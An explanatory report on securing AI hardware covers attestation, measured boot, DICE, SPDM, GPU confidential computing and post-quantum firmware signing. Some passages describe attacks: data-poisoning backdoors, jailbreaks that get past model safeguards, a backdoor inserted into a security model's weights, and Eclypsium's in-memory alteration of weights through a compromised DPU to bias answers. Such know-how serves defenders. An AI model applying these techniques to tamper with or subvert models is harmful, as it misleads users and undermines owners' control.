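# The role of hardware, including semiconductors, in securing AI systems

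## What AI hardware is and what it has to protect

AI hardware is the set of chips and machines that companies use to train and run AI models. The central component is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic these models require, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), a tensor processing unit (TPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU). The machines also contain ordinary processors, memory, storage, network cards and several small computers that manage the other parts. Securing this equipment means keeping attackers from tampering with it and using its features to protect the models and data on it.

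### Inside an AI server

NVIDIA's DGX B200, a typical data-centre machine, has eight B200 GPUs and two Intel Xeon central processors (CPUs) with 56 cores each. The CPUs run the operating system, fetch data and hand out work, while the GPUs do nearly all of the model's arithmetic. The CPUs and GPUs communicate over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard expansion bus of PCs and servers. The GPUs exchange data with one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's own faster connection, through two switches with a combined bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes per second.

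Each kind of processor has its own memory. The CPUs have 2 terabytes of system memory, and the eight GPUs have 180 gigabytes each, for a total of 1,440. The GPU memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked chips in the same package as the processor. Many workstation cards and cheaper accelerators instead use GDDR, a graphics memory with separate chips on the circuit board, where the wiring is easier to probe. The newer HGX Rubin NVL8 also has eight GPUs, and NVIDIA lists it as having 1.6 times the HBM capacity and twice the NVLink bandwidth.

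NVIDIA's *Core Components* describes the B200 machine as having two sets of network cards, one for the traffic of the computation itself and another for storage and management traffic. The cards in the second set are data processing units, which have their own processors. A further port, on a separate "out-of-band" network, connects to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets operators manage the server remotely even when the main system is off. In one NVIDIA rack-scale design, a tray with two CPUs and four GPUs has three such management ports, one from the tray's BMC and two from the data processing units.

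Nearly all of these parts run firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that starts and controls its hardware. An AI server is therefore a small network of computers, most of which its owner never logs into. Someone who alters a part's firmware is working below the operating system, where security software has little visibility.

### What there is to steal or spoil

The most valuable thing in the machine is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The research organisation RAND (2024) explained why thieves would want them most. Reproducing the weights takes training data, algorithms and computing power, and the computing power reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with a copy needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing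 power to run the model.

Theft is one kind of harm among several, and security engineers sort them under three headings. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. Integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed it without authorisation. Availability means that the people entitled to use it can do so reliably and on time. Applied to an AI system, the headings come out like this:

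| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone else has the model | The model gives degraded or planted answers | The service stops; without a backup, the training cost is gone |
| Training data | Private or proprietary records leak | The model trained on the data is corrupted | Training halts |
| Prompts | Users' private information leaks | The model answers an altered question | Requests never reach the model |
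| Results | Private information leaks | Someone acts on a false answer | Answers come late or not at all |

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI)'s *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) gives a longer list of 21 threats to what is stored or running on an AI platform. Eight concern the model and six concern the training data. Only one, eavesdropping, concerns inference data, the material a model handles in use. The document mentions altered inputs and outputs elsewhere, as a consequence of an attacker taking over the whole platform. ETSI does not call the list exhaustive, but it gives inference data little coverage, even though a false answer can do as much damage as a leaked one.

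### Where the weights are readable

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. They are normally stored encrypted, on disks or in cloud storage. To use them, a server copies the encrypted file and gets access to the key, often through a key management system, which holds keys and uses or releases them only for authorised requests. On an ordinary server, the CPU then decrypts the weights into main memory. From there they move over PCIe to the accelerator's memory, where they stay as long as the model is in service.

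Once decrypted, the weights remain in plain form in main memory, on the PCIe link and in accelerator memory. An administrator who controls the operating system can read main memory. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) points to an attack called Hermes, in which a person with physical access to a GPU can extract an entire model from unencrypted PCIe traffic.

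A model's weights have to be decrypted for use because the accelerator multiplies the actual numbers. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, is still too immature for the scale and speed of this work, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Hardware can restrict access to the decrypted weights with a root of trust, remote attestation and a trusted execution environment.

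A root of trust is the part of a system that users have to trust without checking, and all other checks start from it. Designers usually put it in hardware, where malware cannot rewrite it. They also keep it small, because users have to trust every added component without checking it.

Remote attestation is a signed report that shows a distant party what a device is and what software it loaded. The evidence comes from a measured boot. As the device starts, it computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of software and records the hash before that software runs.

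A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the operating system and the machine's operator. ETSI uses a related term, hardware-mediated execution enclave. Confidential computing means processing data inside an attested TEE so that the operator cannot read it.

With these in place, the server can load the weights differently. In one version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, it starts a small loading program inside a TEE on the CPU. The program sends the key management system an attestation report containing a temporary public key. The key management system checks the report and uses the temporary key to encrypt the weights' decryption key, so that only this program can recover it. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them over PCIe. The accelerator decrypts them into private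 memory that the host cannot read. The unencrypted weights exist only in the TEE and the accelerator's private memory, and the server's administrator cannot read either.

The key management system remains a weak point. If it runs in the model owner's cloud account, an intruder who takes over the administrator's login there can change a policy to gain permission to decrypt the weights, even though no chip has failed.

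### Four attackers

How much a given protection is worth depends on what the attacker can reach.

Cloud providers divide servers, and sometimes single GPUs, among several customers, called tenants. A malicious tenant has a legitimate account and tries to get from its own portion into another tenant's. ETSI lists virtual machines, containers and attached hardware devices as starting points for this attack.

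The operator of the machine may be a cloud company, one of its employees, or an intruder who has gained administrator access remotely. Confidential computing assumes that the operator is an attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, for example, assume that the adversary controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Protection against the operator is also useful commercially. A model's owner may want to rent servers without showing the weights to the provider, and a hospital may want answers from the model without showing patient records to either company. The provider would like to be able to prove that it cannot see the weights or the records.

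Someone with physical access, such as a technician, a thief or the customer on whose premises the model runs, can remove disks, attach instruments to the wiring or plug into a debugging port that engineers use to test chips. ETSI's 2023 framework covers exposed ports and stolen disks, but it excludes countermeasures against an attacker who gains complete control of the platform by physical means or by deceiving staff. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) adopted the same threat analysis without change.

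A supply-chain attacker acts before the owner receives the machine, for instance in a chip-design tool, at the factory or in a warehouse. This attacker can corrupt the root of trust itself. Attestation is then of little use, because the corrupted part signs the report.

Many attacks on AI companies don't involve hardware. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* reports that RAND found 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. Physical access and the supply chain are two of the nine. Others include stolen credentials and human weaknesses, such as susceptibility to bribery.

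### Hardware flaws and the properties that counter them

A software company can often send every customer a fix overnight, but a flaw in silicon generally stays for the life of the chip. ETSI's *The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022) notes that mitigations for hardware are often only partial and that the affected equipment can be difficult to reach. It also describes hardware as deeply layered and mostly opaque to any one party. The buyer of a server deals with a manufacturer that bought the accelerator from a chip designer. The designer may have licensed parts of the circuit and had a foundry make the chip, and nobody in that chain can inspect all of the hardware.

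Attackers can infer secrets from a chip's power consumption, but the effort can be prohibitive, which helps defenders. Estimating the effort an attack requires is therefore as important as knowing that the attack exists. Public knowledge of hardware flaws has lagged. When ETSI examined the standard catalogue of weakness types, kept by the non-profit MITRE, 95 of its 918 entries concerned hardware design.

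Five properties do most of the work against the four attackers:

- Provable identity and boot state. A distant party can check that a chip is genuine and that it started with the expected firmware. Without this, an operator could present a fake or altered machine and collect the keys.
- Protection in use. Weights, prompts and results stay closed to other tenants and to the operator while the accelerator is working on them.
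- Memory integrity. Stored numbers stay as written, even when another program on the same chip tries to disturb them. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, cites a University of Toronto demonstration in which one flipped bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.
- Resistance to physical attack and leakage. A person with instruments learns little from the wiring, the power supply or the timing of operations, and cannot easily force errors.
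- Trustworthy manufacture. The chip that arrives matches the chip its designers intended, with nothing added or swapped on the way.

The last of these underlies the rest, because a malicious circuit added at the factory could leak keys or forge reports without any later check detecting it.

### What sound hardware cannot do

All five properties concern whether a machine does what its owners set it to do. They do not cover whether the model is good, and a genuine, untampered chip will multiply poisoned weights as accurately as clean ones.

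Smith and Ingram describe the main attacks that arrive through a model's data or inputs, which the chip processes like any other data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious examples in the training set. One form creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger. In a well-known experiment, a yellow square stuck on a stop sign made the model identify it as a speed limit sign. Evasion alters the input to a model that has already been trained. In one case, changes too faint for people to notice made a model label a school bus an ostrich. Jailbreaking uses crafted prompts to get a language model past its safeguards. Model extraction rebuilds a proprietary model from its answers to many queries, and it can work even if the weights never leave protected memory.

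Attestation offers limited help. A fingerprint of the weights can show that the model in service is the one its owner approved, which detects a substitution or a later edit, but it cannot detect training data that was poisoned before the fingerprint was taken. Similarly, a TEE does not fix vulnerabilities in the program it runs. Smith and Ingram recount that more than 100 malicious models were found on the sharing platform Hugging Face in early 2024, exploiting a file format that can execute an attacker's code when a user loads the model. If a user loads such a file inside a TEE, that code runs in the protected area, next to the decrypted data.

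Hardware still matters because hardware protections are relevant to ordinary intrusions. Smith and Ingram also argue that, for an attacker who already has access to the systems, such an intrusion is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model.

### Standards, normative and informative

Standards set out much of what the industry expects of hardware. A standard is a document of rules or characteristics for repeated use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. ETSI's *Writing World Class Standards* also quotes the European Union's legal definition, under which compliance is voluntary, though a law or a contract can make it compulsory. Normative text sets what conformity requires or recommends, while informative text only explains or illustrates. In normative text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and ETSI allows requirements only in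 certain kinds of document. Its 2023 framework is a Group Report, which is entirely informative, so it contains nothing to conform to. The 2026 document is a Technical Specification, under which a platform "shall" have secure boot, a start-up process that checks the integrity of the software. Protection of the connection between CPU and accelerator is only a "should", so a platform could apparently conform while its weights cross PCIe unencrypted.

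## How a chip proves its identity and the software it runs

A service that holds the key to a model's weights receives requests over a network. A request may come from a genuine accelerator with approved firmware, a genuine accelerator with altered firmware, or an ordinary computer running a program that imitates an accelerator. Remote attestation lets the service tell these cases apart through a chain of steps that starts with a secret inside the chip.

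### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Each chip gets its own random secret at the factory. The manufacturer usually stores it by burning microscopic fuses, which nobody can restore, and only a small block of circuitry can read the secret. The chip derives a private signing key from it. The manufacturer then signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a chip it made. A counterfeiter who copies the certificate still can't sign anything with the private key.

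When the power comes on, the processor first runs its boot ROM, a short program built into the circuit. Neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can change this program once the chip leaves the factory. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra chip, which Nintendo used in its Switch console. NVIDIA could correct chips that were still in production, but the consoles already sold stayed vulnerable.

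The boot ROM loads the first piece of firmware and checks its digital signature, which the publisher made by hashing the file and signing the hash with a private key. The chip's fuses hold a hash of the corresponding public key, so the ROM can confirm that it has the right key and that the signature matches the file. If either check fails, the firmware does not run. Each piece of firmware then checks the next in the same way. This process, called secure boot, blocks unapproved code but produces no evidence for anyone outside the machine.

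Measured boot produces the evidence. Before each component starts, the component before it computes its hash and adds the hash to a special register. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only update it by a fixed rule:

new value = hash(old value followed by hash of component)

The register normally starts at zero. Each new value depends on the old one, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. Only a reset returns the register to zero, and a reset also restarts the machine from the boot ROM. A malicious component cannot hide its own hash, because the previous component records it before the malicious one runs.

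The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, specified these registers in its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), now at version 2.0. A TPM is a separate chip or an isolated block within a larger one. A typical TPM has 24 such registers, and firmware on the main processor can add to them but cannot rewrite them. On request, the TPM signs the values of chosen registers and returns the result, called a quote. The machine also keeps an event log in ordinary memory, listing every component and its hash. The log needs no special protection because a verifier can run the update rule over its entries, and the result will not match the signed value if someone has edited them.

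### One altered byte

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash that treats the data as a number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder as two digits. Three components load in order, with the numbers 4711, 80254 and 3920 standing for their contents. An attacker changes one byte of the second component, the accelerator firmware, shown here as a one-digit change from 80254 to 81254. The attacker has also stolen the publisher's signing key, so the altered file passes secure boot.

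| Component | Hash, approved version | Register afterwards | Hash, altered version | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | – | 00 | – | 00 |
| Boot loader | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Accelerator firmware | 35 | 06 | 65 | 36 |
| Configuration | 40 | 58 | 40 | 51 |

With the approved firmware, the register value 55 followed by the hash 35 makes 5535, which leaves a remainder of 6. The altered firmware makes 5565, which leaves 36. The configuration file is the same in both cases, but the final register values still differ.

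The chip signs the value 51 and sends it with the log and its certificate. The verifier confirms that the certificate comes from the manufacturer and that the signature is valid, then compares 51 with its reference value, 58. The values differ, so the key service withholds the key, and the attacker is left with an encrypted file. The log also shows which component changed. If the attacker edits the log to show 35 for the firmware, the verifier calculates 58 from the log, which doesn't match the signed 51.

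With only 97 possible hashes, an attacker would soon find a malicious file that produced the right one. A standard hash such as SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash.

The example also assumes that the altered firmware cannot reach the signing key. If it could, it would sign 58. A TPM prevents this by keeping the key in separate hardware.

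### Keys that depend on the code

Many network cards, storage drives and small controllers have no TPM. For these the Trusted Computing Group specified the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which needs little more than a secret, a hash function and a lock. Its rule resembles the register update, but it produces secrets instead of a public record:

secret for layer 0 = F(device secret, hash of layer 0's code)

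secret for layer 1 = F(secret for layer 0, hash of layer 1's code)

and so on for each later layer. F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. After the first calculation the hardware locks the device secret until the next reset. Each layer computes the secret for the layer above it, passes that secret on and erases what the layer above must not see.

Each layer also derives a pair of signing keys from its secret and issues a certificate containing the next layer's public key and the hash of that layer's code. A verifier therefore receives a chain of certificates that runs from the manufacturer to the firmware now in use.

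In the earlier example, the altered firmware would receive a different secret and so a different signing key. It couldn't sign as the approved version, because it never had that version's secret. The layer below would already have certified the new key together with the altered firmware's hash.

DICE also helps with recovery. An attacker who breaks into layer 1 learns that layer's secret, but cannot work backwards to layer 0's. Once the vendor fixes the flaw, layer 1's hash changes and the device derives a new secret that the attacker cannot calculate. Data encrypted under the old version's key becomes unreadable after the update unless the device first moves it to the new key. If the flaw is in the boot ROM, no update can restore the chain.

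### Asking for the report and reading it

TPM 2.0 and DICE define what happens inside a device, but an AI server contains many devices that need to be checked. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards body DMTF, defines the messages used to check them. One component, perhaps the CPU or the baseboard management controller (BMC), acts as the requester, and another, such as a GPU or a network card, acts as the responder. After the two agree on a protocol version and algorithms, the requester fetches the responder's certificates, sends it a random number to sign and requests its measurements. They can then set up an encrypted session. SPDM messages can travel over PCIe or over the slower buses that servers use for management.

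The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, defines a common structure for remote attestation in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The device, called the attester, produces evidence about itself. A verifier checks the evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. For model weights, the relying party is the key service.

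These parties can exchange messages in two patterns. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the key service, which passes it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it to the key service. The server can present the same signed result to several relying parties without repeated checks, but the result may become outdated if the server changes after the verifier issues it.

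The architecture doesn't specify a message format. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines one for the IETF. A token is a signed set of claims about a device, written in either CBOR, a compact binary format, or JSON, a text format common on the web. The standard claims include the hardware model, the measurements and a random number that ties the token to one request. Another claim records whether the chip's debugging functions are switched off. A verifier needs this claim because a chip with approved firmware could match every reference value while someone reads its memory through an open debugging port. A token can also contain other tokens, so a single token could cover a server and all eight of its GPUs.

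Caliptra is a root of trust that chip designers can build into a CPU, an accelerator or a network chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. Caliptra has its own small processor, boot ROM and cryptographic circuits, and it uses DICE to derive its keys. The Caliptra project publishes the specification, circuit description and firmware source code, so outsiders can check all three for mistakes. They cannot confirm from the published design that a factory built the same circuit.

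### Stale reports, old firmware and revoked keys

A verifier needs to know that a report is current as well as validly signed, because an attacker could record a report while a server is clean, alter the server and send the recording later. The IETF architecture describes three ways to check that a report is current. With synchronised clocks, the device puts the time in the report, which works only if attackers can't change its clock. With a nonce, the verifier sends a fresh random number and the device includes it in the signed report, which requires an extra exchange of messages. With epoch identifiers, a central service sends every device a new value at intervals, and a verifier accepts reports that contain a recent one.

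A nonce doesn't prevent relaying, in which a compromised server forwards the challenge to a clean machine and returns that machine's answer. The temporary public key in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's scheme counters this, because only the program that produced the report can read the reply.

Attackers can also exploit old firmware. Suppose version 7 of an accelerator's firmware has a security flaw that version 8 fixes. Version 7 still has a genuine signature, so an attacker can reinstall it and use the flaw. To prevent this, vendors give each release a security version number, and the chip stores the lowest acceptable number in fuses. After the update to version 8, the chip burns another fuse, and the boot ROM then rejects version 7.

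If version 8 crashes under an operator's workload, the operator will want version 7 back, but a burned fuse makes that impossible. Each chip also has a limited supply of fuses, so vendors tend to raise the minimum version number only for security fixes. The key service can instead withhold keys from machines on version 7 without stopping the chip from running it. This protects the weights but not other uses of the machine.

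Revocation is meant to stop leaked keys from being trusted. If a key that signs firmware leaks, the chip itself has to stop accepting it, so designers store hashes of several public keys and include fuses that can disable each one. If a single device's key leaks, the manufacturer puts the device's certificate on a list that verifiers have to check. Physical attacks, which a later section covers, have extracted attestation keys, and a thief with such a key can use an ordinary computer to sign any report. An attacker who controls the network can also block access to the list, so verifiers need a rule for when they cannot reach it. If they accept the device anyway, revocation gives little protection against that attacker.

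### Signatures that outlast the chip

Most chips check firmware signatures made with RSA or an elliptic-curve algorithm, usually ECDSA. A large enough quantum computer could derive the private key from the public key in either system, which would let an attacker forge firmware updates. No such computer exists yet, but the code that checks signatures is in the boot ROM, so the algorithm a designer chooses today stays for the life of the chip.

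Short RSA keys are at risk even without a quantum computer. Researchers factored an 829-bit RSA number in 2020 and longer ones in 2026, so firmware that still relies on a 1024-bit key has little safety margin.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved several signature schemes that should resist attacks by quantum computers. They differ mainly in size and in what they require of the signer.

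| Scheme | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, P-384 curve | 96 | 96 | A quantum computer could break it |
| LMS, with a key good for 1,024 signatures | 56 | 1,452 | The signer must never use any part of the key twice |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Large keys and more complex checking |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Large signatures and slow signing |

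LMS suits firmware signing because its security depends only on a hash function and because a vendor signs few releases. An LMS key is a bundle of one-time keys, so the vendor must track which ones it has used. If it signs two files with the same one-time key, an attacker may be able to forge a signature on a third. This could happen if an engineer restores a signing server from a backup that lists used keys as unused. NIST therefore requires vendors to keep LMS private keys inside hardware modules that do not export them.

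In its 2022 guidance for national security systems, the US National Security Agency gave firmware the earliest deadline. It asked suppliers to prefer quantum-resistant firmware signatures by 2025 and to use only those by 2030. It named LMS and a related scheme, XMSS, for this purpose, and also accepts ML-DSA. Caliptra's second generation checks an ECDSA signature together with either an LMS or an ML-DSA signature. An attacker has to break both, which guards against a mistake in the newer mathematics.

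Attestation reports need the same change, since a quantum computer could recover a device's signing key from its certificate and forge reports. DMTF added quantum-resistant algorithms to SPDM in version 1.4. The change is more urgent for equipment that stays in use longer. A factory that keeps a controller for twenty years is more exposed than a data centre that replaces its accelerators after five or six.

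### The verifier's dependence on the vendor

A hash by itself doesn't show whether firmware is acceptable. It has to be compared with a list of good values, and for most accelerators only the vendor can supply that list, because only the vendor has the source code. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes attestation as a process in which the vendor endorses each device before shipping it, the device provides signed claims, and a verifier checks those claims against policy. The abstracts in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* add that manufacturers, distributors and device owners can all provide reference values. An owner can record the hash of firmware on a machine it trusts, but that hash shows only whether the firmware has changed since then, not what the firmware does.

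A single vendor may make the chip, certify its identity, write and sign the firmware, publish the reference values, maintain the revocation list and run the verification service. An organisation that runs its own verifier still depends on the vendor for everything else. Malicious firmware will pass every check if an intruder signs it with the vendor's stolen key and adds its hash to the published reference values, or if a government compels the vendor to sign it and publish its hash.

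Vendors sometimes mishandle keys. In 2024 the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key at the top of their secure boot chain, even though the firmware supplier had labelled the key as one not to trust. The private half of the key had leaked, and anyone who had it could approve their own boot software on those machines.

Open designs reduce this dependence. If the source code is public and anyone can compile it into an identical file, outsiders can calculate the reference value themselves. Caliptra allows this for the root of trust, but the much larger firmware that runs the rest of an accelerator is usually closed. Caliptra also lets a machine's owner add a signature to the vendor's. On machines that use this option, a stolen vendor key would not be enough to install new root-of-trust firmware.

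### What a matching report leaves open

A matching hash shows that the machine loaded the firmware file the vendor approved, but even an honest vendor ships firmware with flaws. The file's hash stays the same when someone discovers a vulnerability in it, so the verifier's policy has to drop the file's reference value once the vulnerability is known.

Intel notes that attestation in confidential computing concentrates on measurements from boot or launch, which leaves a gap while the system runs. An application that starts an hour later may not be measured at all. One remedy is Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files as the system opens them and adds the hashes to a TPM register. However, Bohling, Mueller and colleagues (2020) exploited the interval between checking a file and using it to make Linux run a malicious file while the architecture recorded the hash of a harmless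 one. Small programs that users load into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, also escaped measurement.

These kernel programs show why a check at loading time isn't enough. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that Linux checks each one when it loads but not afterward. Monitoring tools often depend on such programs, so an attacker who compromises one can also falsify the tool's reports. The Alliance describes a MITRE framework that divides continuous attestation into three layers: the hardware, the software that was supposed to load, and the state of the running system. Most of the mechanisms in this section cover the first two. Checking the running state is harder because a working system's memory changes constantly, so there is no single correct hash to compare it with.

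NVIDIA signs models in its online catalogue so that customers can confirm who published a model and that nobody has altered it since. As with firmware, the signature would still be valid if the model had a hidden backdoor when it was signed. Speakers at a conference of the software security group OWASP (2026) described a working backdoor of this kind. They inserted 136 kilobytes of new weights between two layers of a Cisco security model that the company uses in its own security products.

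### Firmware outside the report

A report covers only the devices that contribute to it. A TPM quote from the host may describe the CPU's firmware and operating system in detail but contain nothing about the firmware in the BMC or the network cards. Those devices can still affect the host. A BMC, for example, can reconfigure the server and install firmware.

This makes BMCs attractive targets. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that a company research team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware from data centres and built nine working exploits. Attackers have also used such flaws. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a way to bypass the login on BMCs that run MegaRAC, widely used firmware from AMI. That June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of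 exploited vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity News. It was reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list.

Malicious code in the firmware of a rented server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can remain after the customer who planted it returns the machine. Eclypsium demonstrated this in 2019 with an attack it named Cloudborne. The cloud provider wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system, but the planted code is still in the BMC when the next customer rents the server.

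A root of trust in the BMC can detect the change, as long as the provider checks it between tenants and the verifier requires a report from it. SPDM makes such checks possible for each device in a server. Collecting reference values from every supplier and keeping them current is laborious, since a server may contain firmware from a dozen companies.

### Altered weights on an NVIDIA platform

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on an attack that starts in these neglected devices and changes a model's answers. NVIDIA was a partner in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). Eclypsium had given its findings in advance to CNN, which reported them in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026).

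According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account of the research (Kalaycı, 2026), the attack works only if the attacker already controls the server's BMC or its data processing unit (a network card with its own processors) and certain security settings are off. From the data processing unit, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory. Like other PCIe devices, the unit can access memory without going through the CPU's operating system, so security software running there may not detect the attack.

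Eclypsium used this access to change a model's weights while the model was in service. In one test, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack took less than a minute and users saw no sign of it, according to a Taiwanese report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). The tests show that an attacker can push a model towards a chosen answer while it still appears to work normally, but two tests are too few to show how reliably this can be done.

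Quiet changes of this kind may be more dangerous than ones that break the model. Eclypsium's report also covers models that write software. A small change could bias such a model towards weaker certificate checks or unsafe third-party code (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). The flaw would then spread to every program that included the model's output.

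Measured boot would not have detected the altered weights. The attacker changed them later and only in memory, so the host could have started with approved software and the weights file could have matched its signature. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the state that produces the answers. Attestation of the data processing unit or BMC might have revealed the intrusion if the attacker had altered that device's firmware and the verifier had asked for its report. An attacker who exploited a flaw in approved firmware without changing the stored file could have avoided that check too.

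According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this path. The usual protection is an input-output memory management unit, a circuit that limits which parts of memory each attached device can reach. If it confines the data processing unit to a few network buffers, that device cannot access the weights. This is consistent with Eclypsium's account, in which the attack works only when the protections are off. Kalaycı reports that Eclypsium also said security controls are only as effective as their configuration and use.

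The practical risk therefore depends on how many operators leave these protections off. Some operators of servers without virtual machines have a reason to, because NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide for its multi-GPU library warns that this kind of memory management can slow or hang direct traffic between GPUs on those servers. An operator who follows performance advice may unintentionally remove a security barrier.

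Eclypsium sells tools that check firmware, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such dangers, but two outside hardware security experts reviewed its findings for CNN and judged them credible. The company also said the attack was not specific to NVIDIA's hardware, which is plausible because direct memory access is a general feature of PCIe devices.

Operators can require this protection before a server receives the weights. A verifier could require evidence that memory restrictions are on and that every device able to reach main memory runs approved firmware. The key service would then withhold the key from a server set up like the one in the demonstration. Someone could still change the settings after the key arrives. In a trusted execution environment, the processor itself prevents this by blocking outside devices from the protected memory, whatever the operator's settings.

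## How models and data are protected while an accelerator processes them

Once the key service releases the key, the weights must move from the CPU to the GPU and stay private there while the model is in service. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU protects the weights only until they leave the CPU. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to extend this protection to the accelerator, with a feature that shipped in July 2023. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey by elsiejang1 published on a personal blog in early 2026, reports that NVIDIA began the research around 2019 because one customer asked for it.

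### From the CPU to the GPU

Protection starts with a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines, can normally read everything in them. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts the memory with a key that never leaves the processor, so the hypervisor and the server's administrators can access only encrypted data. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's current version is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's GPU protection normally requires one of the two.

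NVIDIA's driver, running inside that virtual machine, then opens an SPDM session with a small control processor on the GPU. The two sides agree on a shared secret across the untrusted PCIe link and derive a separate key for each kind of traffic. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) lists 44 of these keys on an H100. A verifier in the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report, and the GPU runs programs only after that check succeeds.

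The GPU still cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, because the CPU blocks every attached device from it. The driver therefore uses a staging buffer, or bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. To send a block of weights, software in the virtual machine encrypts it and copies the result into the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted block, checks it, decrypts it and writes it to protected GPU memory. Answers return the same way in reverse. The operator can read the buffer but sees only encrypted data.

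The encryption method, AES-GCM, also attaches a tag computed from the data and the key, so the receiver rejects any altered block. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each side keeps its own count of messages and uses the count in the encryption. Resending a recorded block therefore fails, because the receiver's count has increased since the block was first sent.

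Most of the GPU's memory becomes a "compute protected region" (Gu and colleagues give 90% as an example). A firewall stops the host from reading this region over PCIe. While a program works on protected data, the hardware confines the program to the region, so it cannot write unencrypted data where the operator can see it. Data leaves the region only through engines that encrypt it.

The GPU also disables its debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. The baseboard management controller (BMC) gets little more than health readings. The GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before another customer can use it.

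### Encrypted on the way, fenced off in memory

The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU relies on access control alone to protect them there, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) gives this as the reason that work inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but this appears to be a mistake.

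| Where the weights are | Encrypted? | What keeps the operator out |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's memory | Yes | A key held inside the CPU |
| Staging buffer and PCIe link | Yes | Session keys shared by the driver and the GPU |
| GPU memory | No | The firewall and the sealed chip package |
| GPU processing cores | No | The same |
| NVLink between GPUs | Only from Blackwell onwards | Keys held by the GPUs |

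An attacker who gets past a firewall can use the weights behind it, but one who copies encrypted memory cannot use the weights without the key.

NVIDIA argues that an attacker would have to open the chip package and probe the connections between the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), an attack its threat model excludes as impractical. This argument is weaker for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card that also supports confidential computing, because its GDDR7 memory is outside the package.

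RAND's 2024 report on securing weights sets a stricter standard, requiring the TEE to include protection against physical attacks at the fourth of its five security levels. RAND noted that GPUs of the time did not meet this requirement, as elsiejang1 reports.

### What researchers at IBM and Ohio State found

Most of NVIDIA's system is closed, so Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University had source code only for the driver modules that run in the operating system's kernel. They modified the modules to log traffic with the GPU, intercepted the encryption calls made by NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, and compared the results with the company's patents and presentations.

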